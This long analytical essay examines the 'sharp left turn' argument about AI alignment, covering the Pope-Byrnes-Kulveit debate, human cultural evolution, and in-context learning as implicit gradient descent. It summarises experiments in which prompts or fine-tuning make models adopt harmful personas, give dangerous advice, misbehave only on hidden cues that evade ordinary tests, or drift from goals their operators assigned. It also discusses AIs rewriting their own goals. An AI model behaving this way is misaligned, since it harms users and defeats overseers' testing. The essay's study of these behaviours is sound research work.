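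Gains made outside gradient descent aren't sufficient for the argument either, because an AI with good goals could read a chemistry textbook and use what it learned to make medicines. Soares also needs his claim that the slopes supply abilities but not alignment, which he mostly asserts in the follow-up without arguing for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the wider case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and doesn't specify where the superintelligence's last gains come from. In the book's online supplement, they discuss how AIs may change their own goals, but only as one of many complications. They write in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that the difficulty of predicting an AI's goals is "overdetermined", meaning that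 there would be enough reason to expect it even without any one of its causes.

Capability gains made outside gradient descent are therefore one of several possible routes to a sharp left turn. Only some replies depend on them, most of all the reply to Hebbar. Someone who makes the argument about training alone can still use Yudkowsky's asymmetry, but can't use Soares's answer to a person who assumes the developers have a perfect objective and expects training on it to be enough.

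### New goals or lost corrections

Another of Soares's readers asked whether learning between gradient updates introduces new misaligned goals or just stops gradient-based methods from correcting existing ones. The reader saw no reason why this kind of learning would be particularly likely to go wrong. Perhaps the bad goals come from familiar causes, such as training that rewards a goal that works only in the training environment.

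The 2022 essays mostly describe losing the means to correct existing faults. In his reply on ELK, Soares says that misalignments an AI "previously didn't notice within itself" become relevant because of its new abilities. These faults already existed, but developers can no longer rely on gradients to remove them. In his reply to Hebbar, the AI becomes more capable while its alignment fails to keep up. The first essay comes closer to describing a new fault, because the AI's growing competence overrides its trained willingness to be shut down, but its underlying goal needn't have changed.

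On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares gave another example of an old fault that new technology made harmful. Humans evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food, which led their ancestors to eat healthily. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what they liked and what was good for them became a big one.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They argue that an AI that can change itself will use its current preferences to choose its future ones, and that small accidents in its early thinking could lead to very different results. For example, training might give an AI an urge to explore, which the AI might later recognise as a crude substitute for calculating what new information is worth. Unless it also valued curiosity for its own sake, it might remove the urge, even though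 people would want it to stay curious.

They also restate the old asymmetry between beliefs and goals without referring to a training loss. An AI that keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix them, because good predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it has no such reason to change that goal, because pursuing it is an excellent way to get enormous cheesecakes. In this version, the AI's own planning corrects its beliefs but leaves its goals unchanged, as Yudkowsky had said gradient descent would.

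This is a forecast about future systems. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the AIs of 2025 understood their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect later AIs to learn to edit their weights, or to design new AIs that are easier to understand. They write that any early success at giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" if the AI then decided it would rather have different goals.

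If capability gains made outside gradient descent merely put an AI beyond correction, developers could still succeed by giving it the right goals beforehand. One reader of Soares's follow-up hoped that an AI would begin to understand its situation and protect its own values while gradient descent was still the main source of its abilities. The reader also suggested continuing the gradient updates while the AI learns by other means. Evolution could not do the same, because it changed only the genome, based on how the resulting lives turned out.

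If reflection can also create bad goals, giving an AI good goals beforehand isn't enough, because those goals have to survive the AI's own revisions. The cheesecake argument doesn't show that they won't, since an AI that wholeheartedly wanted what its developers wanted would endorse that goal on reflection, just as an AI that wanted cheesecakes would endorse wanting them. The danger is greater for an AI with a mixture of drives, only some of them humane, because it could use the others to decide which drives to keep.

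## Does human history show learning outrunning the process that built the learner?

Soares's main example of capability gains from outside the process that built the learner was human culture, and nobody in the debate has offered another precedent on the same scale. The outer process is natural selection, which built the human brain, and the inner process is the learning that brains then do. As Byrnes points out, people 100,000 years ago made stone tools, and people with basically the same brains now make nuclear weapons.

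Culture made the difference, because it let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned, which researchers call the ratchet effect. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* explains that innovations build on one another until people can do things that no individual could have invented alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people made stone tools that were probably too difficult to learn to make just by watching.

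Human genes kept changing in the meantime. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found strong signs of recent selection. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* reports that they identified 479 genetic variants that selection very probably favoured in the last 10,000 years, with immune-related traits especially affected. Better resistance to disease doesn't explain how humans became able to build nuclear weapons. But "the same brains" is an approximation, and natural selection may have kept improving the brain's organisation for much of our species' history without leaving clear traces in the skull.

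### One part in ten thousand

Quintin Pope accepts that culture vastly outran the genes. He argues that it did so for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

In most species, an animal learns throughout its life and then dies, and nearly everything it has learned is lost. Only the genes carry much over to the next generation, and they change very little each time. To estimate how much learning is wasted, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

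2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

If culture passes on one part in 10,000 of this, the next generation still inherits the equivalent of about 120,000 updates. Natural selection makes one update per generation. Pope rounds the ratio and says culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The calculation counts one brain update as equal to one generation of genetic change, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. His figure of one part in 10,000 is a cautious guess. But the conclusion isn't very sensitive to that number, because culture would keep pace with genetic change even if only one part in 1.2 billion were passed on.

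On this account, brains had been learning a huge amount all along, and culture let people pass on learning that had previously been lost. No sudden improvement in the brain was needed. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result.

AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the computation spent on the old ones. But each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest one. Reusing all that work perfectly would therefore add about 11%, far less than a factor of 100,000.

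### Other animals have culture too

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in October 2023 that Pope's history of evolution was speculative at best. Many animals pass on what they learn by teaching their young, by letting them imitate, or by changing their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make the same one. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation. If preserving knowledge beyond an individual's death were enough to produce rapid gains in capability, other species should have made such gains too.

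Later research supports him on the facts about animals. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new land. At first they didn't migrate, but over several generations they travelled further and got better at finding fresh grass. However, *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals limited and contested.

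Even a little cultural transmission is a problem for Pope's arithmetic. Suppose a chimpanzee's brain also makes 1.2 billion updates in a generation, and one in a million is passed on to the next generation. Chimpanzee culture should then advance about 1,000 times faster than chimpanzee genes. Yet chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years without going on to build much else.

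Pope replied that these channels are saturated, so they give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provide, not a growing one. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose every generation discovers 10 units of knowledge from scratch and forgets 10% of what it inherited. Existing knowledge also leads to new discoveries, worth 5% of the inherited stock in one species and 15% in another.

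| Generations | Stock if knowledge adds 5% | Stock if knowledge adds 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 126 |
| 50 | 185 | 2,093 |
| 100 | 199 | 26,100 |
| 200 | 200 | 3.5 million |

The first species has a culture, but forgetting eventually cancels out discovery and the stock never exceeds 200. The second species gains more than it forgets, so its stock grows without limit. After ten generations the two still look fairly similar.

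This makes Pope's claim that only humans took off defensible again, but it doesn't explain what carried them past the threshold. Kulveit suspects it may have been something quite small, such as symbolic language, which would let people use their existing channels far more efficiently. He imagines a world in which a human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that greatly improves its chances of survival. A species there could have ample capacity to copy and still lack those bits. Morgan and Feldman instead suggest that human culture is open-ended in what it can vary.

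If Kulveit is right, Pope can't conclude that AI is past the danger just because developers already preserve what their models learn. An AI might store plenty of knowledge and still lack some small thing that would make it grow on its own. But Kulveit doesn't claim to know that such a thing exists, and he is also sceptical of drawing strong conclusions about AI from human evolution.

### What a repeat would require

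Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as humans:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner learner, whose own training objective doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. It would be reckless and a poor way to get a capable AI. One well-known training method with an inner and an outer loop spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. Pope concludes that a ratio of even several orders of magnitude is implausible, let alone nine.

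He concedes that AI progress could speed up suddenly through two feedback loops. AIs could contribute to AI research and so help produce better AIs, which could then contribute more. They could also seek out new training data, for instance by running fast cycles of biology experiments to improve at bioengineering. He thinks both loops would be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study beforehand. He considers the second riskier, because a model gets its values mostly from its data, and repeated training on its own outputs could change those values in strange ways.

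Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected all three conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that an inner learner has the same effects whether or not anyone created it deliberately. It needs to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, but not billions of times better. The outer process can also supervise it and still fail to control it. Natural selection does limit cultures that are bad at producing children (monasteries stay small unless they recruit from outside), but it hasn't kept culture as a whole aimed at reproduction.

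Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two feedback loops closely resemble culture. People work out how to teach other people, and they prepare material for their children to learn from. The loops could be much weaker than human culture and still be dangerous, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a repeat of the human case, not for every way an AI could go wrong. That's a fair defence, but it makes the list less reassuring, because an AI could meet none of the three conditions and still outrun its developers by some other route.

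The two also disagreed about whether human history is evidence at all. Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. That would surely make a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, so what really happened must make it seem more likely. Pope thinks such a world is almost impossible. His reasoning can be written using Bayes' rule, where G is the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to take sharp left turns:

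new odds of G = old odds of G × P(human turn if G) / P(human turn if not G)

Pope thinks Soares assumes that the human turn was almost certain if G is true and almost impossible if it isn't, which would make the turn very strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the waste in evolution made the turn almost certain whether or not G is true. On that view, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the turn barely changes the odds of G.

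Many views between these two are possible. If the turn had a 50% chance without G, the ratio is 2, and someone who gave G a 20% chance should raise it to 33%. Kulveit's objection matters because Pope can put the chance of the turn without G near 100% only if he knows what caused the turn. I think the human case is some evidence for G, but nobody knows enough to say how much.

### Long chains of thought

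Pope wrote in April 2023, before developers began training language models to reason at length before answering. A commenter on his essay later asked whether extremely long chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, more or less meet his three conditions. The model does a lot of work in the chain, and training may reward only the final answer.

Another reader thought that two differences remained. Training, unlike natural selection, can respond to the steps in a chain of reasoning as well as to the result. The model also keeps its weights, which already contain a representation of human values, instead of beginning each chain as a newborn. The reader expected the first difference to disappear as developers moved to forms of reasoning more efficient than human language.

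Pope's second condition is also hard to meet with one chain. His estimate has 1.2 billion steps, about 12,000 times as many as a chain of 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and writing a token may teach the model much less than a brain update teaches a person. A training run could produce 12,000 such chains between two gradient updates. But if the model can't read the other chains while writing one, the chains are like a generation of animals that can't teach, and only the gradient update can pass on anything the model learned in them. Saved notes would let the model start one chain from what it had worked out in another.

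### Generation, selection and accumulation

According to Byrnes, notes alone would not be enough. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope has explained only one of the three things that let human knowledge grow. People generate ideas and pass them on, select the better ones, and keep building on those with no fixed end. Pope stresses that humans pass on far more information than other animals do and that language models resemble humans in this respect. But without selection, a large flow of information can fill up with nonsense.

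The selection can come from experiments, or from people's sense of whether an idea fits with everything else they know. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data or a program to check their proofs.

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no publicly available AI had all three to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can drop the belief for good, and a new edition of a textbook can leave it out. A language model's correction lasted only within its current input unless developers trained on it. Byrnes's judgement is now almost two years old, and models that save notes and code can already accumulate some of what they learn. They still need a reliable way to decide which notes to keep.

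Experiments on people give both Pope and Byrnes some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which volunteers took turns to improve paper aeroplanes, baskets and other objects, each learning from those before. Progress was more likely when they could teach or talk, which fits Pope's emphasis on transmission. But some groups improved simply by copying successful designs, without understanding why they worked, so selection doesn't always require deep insight. It is much harder, though, to tell which of two economic theories is right than which paper aeroplane flies furthest.

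In the comments under his essay, Pope agreed that an AI can improve on its own as long as it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. He expected this to work well in chess and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and to stall in most other fields once the AI's judgements no longer matched the real quality of its outputs. Byrnes replied that judgement can improve with practice, as it does in mathematicians. How fast an AI could improve beyond its training depends heavily on which of them is right about fields with no automatic check.

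Human history shows that a learner can keep improving far faster than the process that built it. Our species is about 300,000 years old and started farming only about 12,000 years ago. That is sudden compared with evolution, but slow enough to give any human supervisor plenty of time to react. Human history also doesn't show that a system can go this far with its weights fixed, since human brains physically change as they learn.

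### Options the designer never tested

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who represents an AI's programmers. Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She can't give them that goal directly, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, where it works well, then leaves it to run until 2025.

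People now explore imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors. They take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger evolution gave them, and contraceptives because they want sex without children. Humans still have the drives that evolution gave them, but those drives now produce behaviour that never appeared while evolution was shaping them.

A distribution shift occurs when a system faces situations unlike those it was built or tested for. The change usually comes from outside, as when the climate cools or a new predator arrives. Here people caused it themselves by inventing things, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. The inventiveness that makes the learner more capable also gives it options its designer never tested. More testing beforehand can't fully solve this, because the options don't exist until the learner comes up with them.

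It's not obvious that things went badly for Ev. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who both wrote replies to the evolution argument, think Ev should be fairly satisfied. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that human drives serve reproduction partly because they don't match it exactly. An animal that had to work out how each meal would affect its number of descendants might do worse than one that got hungry. Byrnes says we can't say whether Ev would be pleased, because he made her up, but that she would certainly be surprised.

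Pope objects to treating the modern world as a test that human goals failed. A child born today learns from new experiences with a new brain, rather than being trained in ancient Africa and then moved to a city. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore more like two models trained on different data, and it would be no surprise if they wanted different things. Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting, since developers will also keep training new models on new data. But the objection weakens the comparison between humans and an AI that goes on learning from its input after training, because that AI starts with the goals it learned in training.

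Unlike Ev, developers can also describe what they want in great detail, and they don't have to leave for 100,000 years. Byrnes takes close supervision seriously but doubts that people could keep up with an AI that constantly finds new ideas for itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about trained AIs should now count for far more than a loose comparison with evolution.

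Human history supports Soares much less on goals than on speed. It shows that drives which worked in testing can have unexpected results once a learner starts to remake its surroundings. But Ev never managed to give people the goal she had in mind, so we can't learn from their history whether that goal would have lasted.

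## Is in-context learning really outside gradient descent?

A language model can learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains a few messages in a made-up code along with their solutions, the model may decode the next message correctly, even though nobody trained it on that code.

Calling in-context learning "outside gradient descent" could mean that no gradient update changes the weights, that the model doesn't optimise anything as it reads, or that training has no influence on what it learns from a prompt. The first claim is the narrowest and is true by definition. Soares's reply to Hebbar needs only that claim, because developers can't use gradients to correct learning that happens between one update and the next. But if training largely determines what a model can learn from a prompt, a theory of training may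 still explain much of in-context learning.

### A gradient step inside the network

Some transformers carry out gradient descent as they process their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how a single attention layer can take one step of gradient descent.

An attention layer lets a transformer use the earlier parts of its input. For each new item, it computes how well the item matches each earlier one, multiplies information from the earlier items by these match strengths and adds up the results. Ordinary attention also rescales the match strengths so they sum to 1. Linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues used, omits this rescaling.

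Suppose a prompt gives two examples, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4, and then asks for the answer to input 3. One way to find the rule is to fit the formula y = wx by gradient descent. With half the average squared error as the loss,

L(w) = ¼[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 1.25(w − 2)²

The slope is 2.5(w − 2). From w = 0, a step of size 0.2 raises w by 0.2 × 5, to 1. The next step raises it by 0.5, to 1.5.

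A linear attention layer can make the same prediction without storing w anywhere. It takes the product of two inputs as their match strength, multiplies each example's answer by it, and scales the total by the step size divided by the number of examples:

(0.2 / 2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

This is what w = 1 predicts for input 3. The layer also subtracts the prediction from w = 1 from each example's answer, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer does the same sum with these remainders and gets 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

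| Layers | Implicit weight w | Remainders of the two answers | Prediction for input 3 | Loss on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 and 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

The loss in the table measures how well w fits the two examples in this prompt. A different prompt would have a different loss, with its lowest point at another value of w. The training loss is the transformer's average error over a huge number of prompts, and it depends on the transformer's own weights. Those weights don't change as w goes from 0 to 2, so the training loss doesn't either.

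Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out weights that make a layer behave like this, then checked whether training produces them. They trained a single linear attention layer on newly generated regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained layer performed just like one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves a similar result for a task in which the transformer predicts the next item in a sequence. Under certain assumptions, including one about the starting weights, minimising the training loss produces a transformer that takes one gradient step on a separate, internal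 loss.

Gradient descent can therefore produce a network that does its own gradient descent on a different loss. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimisation, and they were worried about it before anyone had found such a clear example. This example is harmless because the inner loss is the error on a regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain only a limited part of how real transformers learn in context.

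### The prompt as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found a more general link between prompts and weights. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small ordinary network, which first multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Suppose for simplicity that the output and the matrix are single numbers. The weight is 3, and the attention layer outputs 4 without the prompt and 6 with it, so the prompt raises the product from 12 to 18. Raising the weight to 4.5 without the prompt would have had the same effect.

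With real layers, the required change is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where W is the weight matrix, a is the attention output without the prompt, and δ is the difference that the prompt makes to it. Of all the changes that produce the same result at this point in the network, this is the smallest. Dherin and colleagues checked a version of the formula in a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theory to every position in the input and to more realistic layers, though they tested it only on simple regression.

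The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so the prompt doesn't move the model to a new point in the loss landscape. The weight change that would reproduce the prompt's effect depends on which token the model is processing, so in general no single new setting of the weights can replace the prompt exactly. The formula also works for random weights, before a network has learned anything, so it can't by itself explain why some networks learn from their prompts and others don't.

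Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, one for each token of the prompt. They point out that this is partly algebra. Any series of changes can be written as gradient steps if we can choose a new loss for each step. These steps don't involve the training loss, and the changes from a nonsense prompt can be written this way as well as those from a helpful one.

Their experiment gives better evidence of real learning. They compared the implicit changes with the changes from fine-tuning on the same regression examples. The two sets of changes pointed in very similar directions and lowered the error at a similar rate.

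### Doubts about real language models

All of this evidence comes from transformers trained on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that it shows only that some weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent. A model that learned from ordinary text might have quite different weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of the matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. LLaMA's actual matrices are much less sparse.

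In-context learning also depends on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, because it adds up the gradients for all the examples before it updates the weights. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples in ten orders and found that the order heavily affected its predictions. It affected them even more than it affected the results of SGD and another common training method, both of which can process examples one at a time.

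Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples also changed its predictions differently from putting them in the prompt, and usually worked less well. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model uses the prompt to identify a task it has already partly learned, while fine-tuning on so few examples tends to overfit. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

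This makes it unlikely that large language models simply fine-tune themselves on their prompts, though it doesn't contradict Dherin's formula, which holds however the model computes its answer. The models may still optimise in some other way as they read, since searching for the rule that best fits a set of examples is also optimisation.

### How training builds the ability

Shen's suggestion gives training a large role, because a model can recognise only what it has already learned. Training also has to build the ability to use the prompt. The small language model that Murfet's group tracked through training developed this ability late. After learning common word pairs and longer phrases, it formed an induction circuit in two steps. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again, so a surname is easier to predict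 the second time a story mentions it. The model became much better at using earlier text only when the second half of the circuit formed.

A much smaller transformer, trained on regression, also learned in stages, first to guess the average answer and then to use the examples in its prompt. Since the local learning coefficient detects such stages, the loss-landscape reading can help identify when the ability to learn in context appears, even though it doesn't describe the in-context learning itself.

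Training also determines which conclusions a model draws from a prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied small transformers on three kinds of task. In one, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next ball. It can memorise the urns from its training and work out which one the balls came from, or it can count the colours in the prompt, which works for any urn.

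Suppose that training used just two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. The prompt lists 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. The 80% urn fits these draws much better than the other, so a memoriser assigns the next ball an 80% chance of being red. A counter assigns it about 60%, the share of red balls in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the prediction would be 70%.

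In this model, training alone determines the weights. A thousand more draws at the same rate would leave the prediction at 70%, however clearly they showed that the urn was new. The log-odds of memorising after N steps of training are

γN^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

The loss advantage is how much better memorising predicts the training data. The complexity penalty depends on how much longer a program for memorising would be, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data for each strategy. They fitted only three numbers, α, γ and one inside the penalty, to each kind of task. The balance they predicted between the strategies correlated with the observed balance at 0.98 or higher.

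Carroll and colleagues found much the same trade-off in their regression transformers. A theory of training can therefore sometimes predict how a model will learn from its prompt. But Wurgaft's tasks allowed essentially two strategies, both known in advance, and nobody has a list of the strategies available to a large language model.

### A landscape of beliefs

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They showed it up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers to statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The answers fitted a personality, such as a psychopath's or a moral nihilist's, and the model then had to answer a new question.

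They treat the examples as evidence about which character the model should play:

log-odds after the prompt = log-odds before it + evidence from the examples

Training sets the odds before the prompt. Say they are 1 to 1,000 against the psychopath, and each example doubles them. The probability of answering in character then goes like this:

| Examples | Odds for the character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
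| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

Steady evidence produces a sudden change in behaviour. In Llama, later examples counted for less than earlier ones, but the curve had the same S shape. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the curve by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Steering changed the starting odds, so the model needed more or fewer examples before it switched. Their predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

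This suggests a kind of landscape for what happens in context. Each point is a set of probabilities for different characters or strategies, and each character's height is how badly it predicts the text. If the text keeps coming from one source, the model's beliefs move towards the character that predicts it best, so that character is an attractor even though the weights never change.

This landscape differs from the one in training because its heights depend on the prompt, although training supplies the characters and their starting odds. The heights may also change with the agent's behaviour, because an agent writes much of its own context as it works. A character that gains a small advantage can produce text that counts as evidence for the same character. If that happens, knowing the landscape at the start is no longer enough to predict where the agent will end up.

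### Bad advice in the prompt

Alignment researchers care most about whether a prompt can change a model's behavior as well as its skill. They already knew that fine-tuning could change behavior in surprising ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes Betley and colleagues' original discovery that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This spread from one bad behavior to many others is called emergent misalignment.

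The loss-landscape reading explains the fine-tuning version quite well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues compared generally misaligned models with models that had learned to misbehave on only one topic. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances, so training was more likely to reach it and stay there.

Afonin and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with examples in a prompt, without changing the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which conditions produce it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions, many of them unrelated. About 30% of the new answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the advice as the model's own way of answering, compared with fewer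 than 1% when it presented the same advice as documents to consult. In one case, someone who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help. The model recommended cutting off the person's social support when the advice had been presented as its own, but recommended gradual language learning and meeting people when the advice had been presented as documents.

Asking Gemini to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate for financial advice from 0% to 68%. The same request had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice. So the effect required both bad behaviour in the prompt and a request to continue it.

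The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 percentage points for financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. More examples didn't always widen the gap. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model started to refuse.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model that follows instructions will behave badly when instructed to. When they added a system message that described the text as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105 in each of four tests. Gemini had evidently kept its ability to behave well. I think it's better to describe this as a change in the role the model was playing than as the loss of a goal.

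### Harmless facts and a harmful character

A prompt can change how a model behaves without containing any bad behaviour. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was given true and harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked, as if the model were answering questions about itself. After about six facts, it identified as Hitler half the time. After about ten, it nearly always did, and its alignment score on five unrelated questions had dropped from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve fitted the change in identity well.

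Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds produced no comparable change when placed in the prompt, even with 90 examples, although fine-tuning on the same kinds of facts had changed models in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a character the model already learned well in training. If so, the prompt selects among behaviors that training made possible, and developers could in principle search for the dangerous ones beforehand.

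In the same experiments, training and prompting worked against each other. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to play Hitler, then filled its prompt with a normal AI assistant's answers. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. By then, fine-tuning had shifted the starting odds too far for the evidence in the prompt to make up for it.

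They also tied the character to a special tag. They put the tag on the facts about Hitler but not on an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, and Llama then played Hitler almost only when the question carried the tag. *Conditional misalignment* reports a related problem with fine-tuned models. Mixing harmless data into the training, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can make a misaligned model look safe in ordinary tests, but it misbehaves again when a question contains cues from the original training. A model may therefore pass a test only because no question included the right cue.

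These results don't quite fit Soares's picture, in which learning outside training supplies abilities and leaves alignment behind. The prompt changed conduct very easily, for better as well as for worse. But Yudkowsky's asymmetry has a counterpart here. If a model guesses the wrong rule for a code, the next example in the prompt will expose the mistake, whereas if it adopts a cruel character that fits the text, more text of the same kind will only confirm the choice.

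The sharp left turn combines a large gain in capability with a change in behaviour, and none of the experiments shows both together. Gemini and Llama didn't become more capable when they adopted the bad behaviour, so we can't tell whether a prompt that made a model much more capable would also change its behaviour.

### Opinions and assigned goals

Long tasks fill a model's context with much more text than these short prompts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Its choices in tasks that required tool use changed in 40.6% of cases. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading books and other long texts.

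Changing position after an argument isn't necessarily a fault, and some of these questions have no agreed answer. It's more worrying that reading for another purpose can have the same effect. When GPT-5 did its own research on a topic, only 1.7% of its stated positions changed, but 9.9% of its choices did. Geng and colleagues would have missed most of the change if they had measured only its stated positions.

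Other experiments test whether agents keep the goals they are given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found that all the agents they tested drifted from their goals to some degree under pressure in long tasks. They linked the drift partly to the agents' growing tendency to copy patterns from the context, which ran to more than 100,000 tokens.

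*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to choose low-emission companies instead. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted from this goal, but the newer ones kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps.

The researchers then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the direct pressure, continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting generally did better. But even with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

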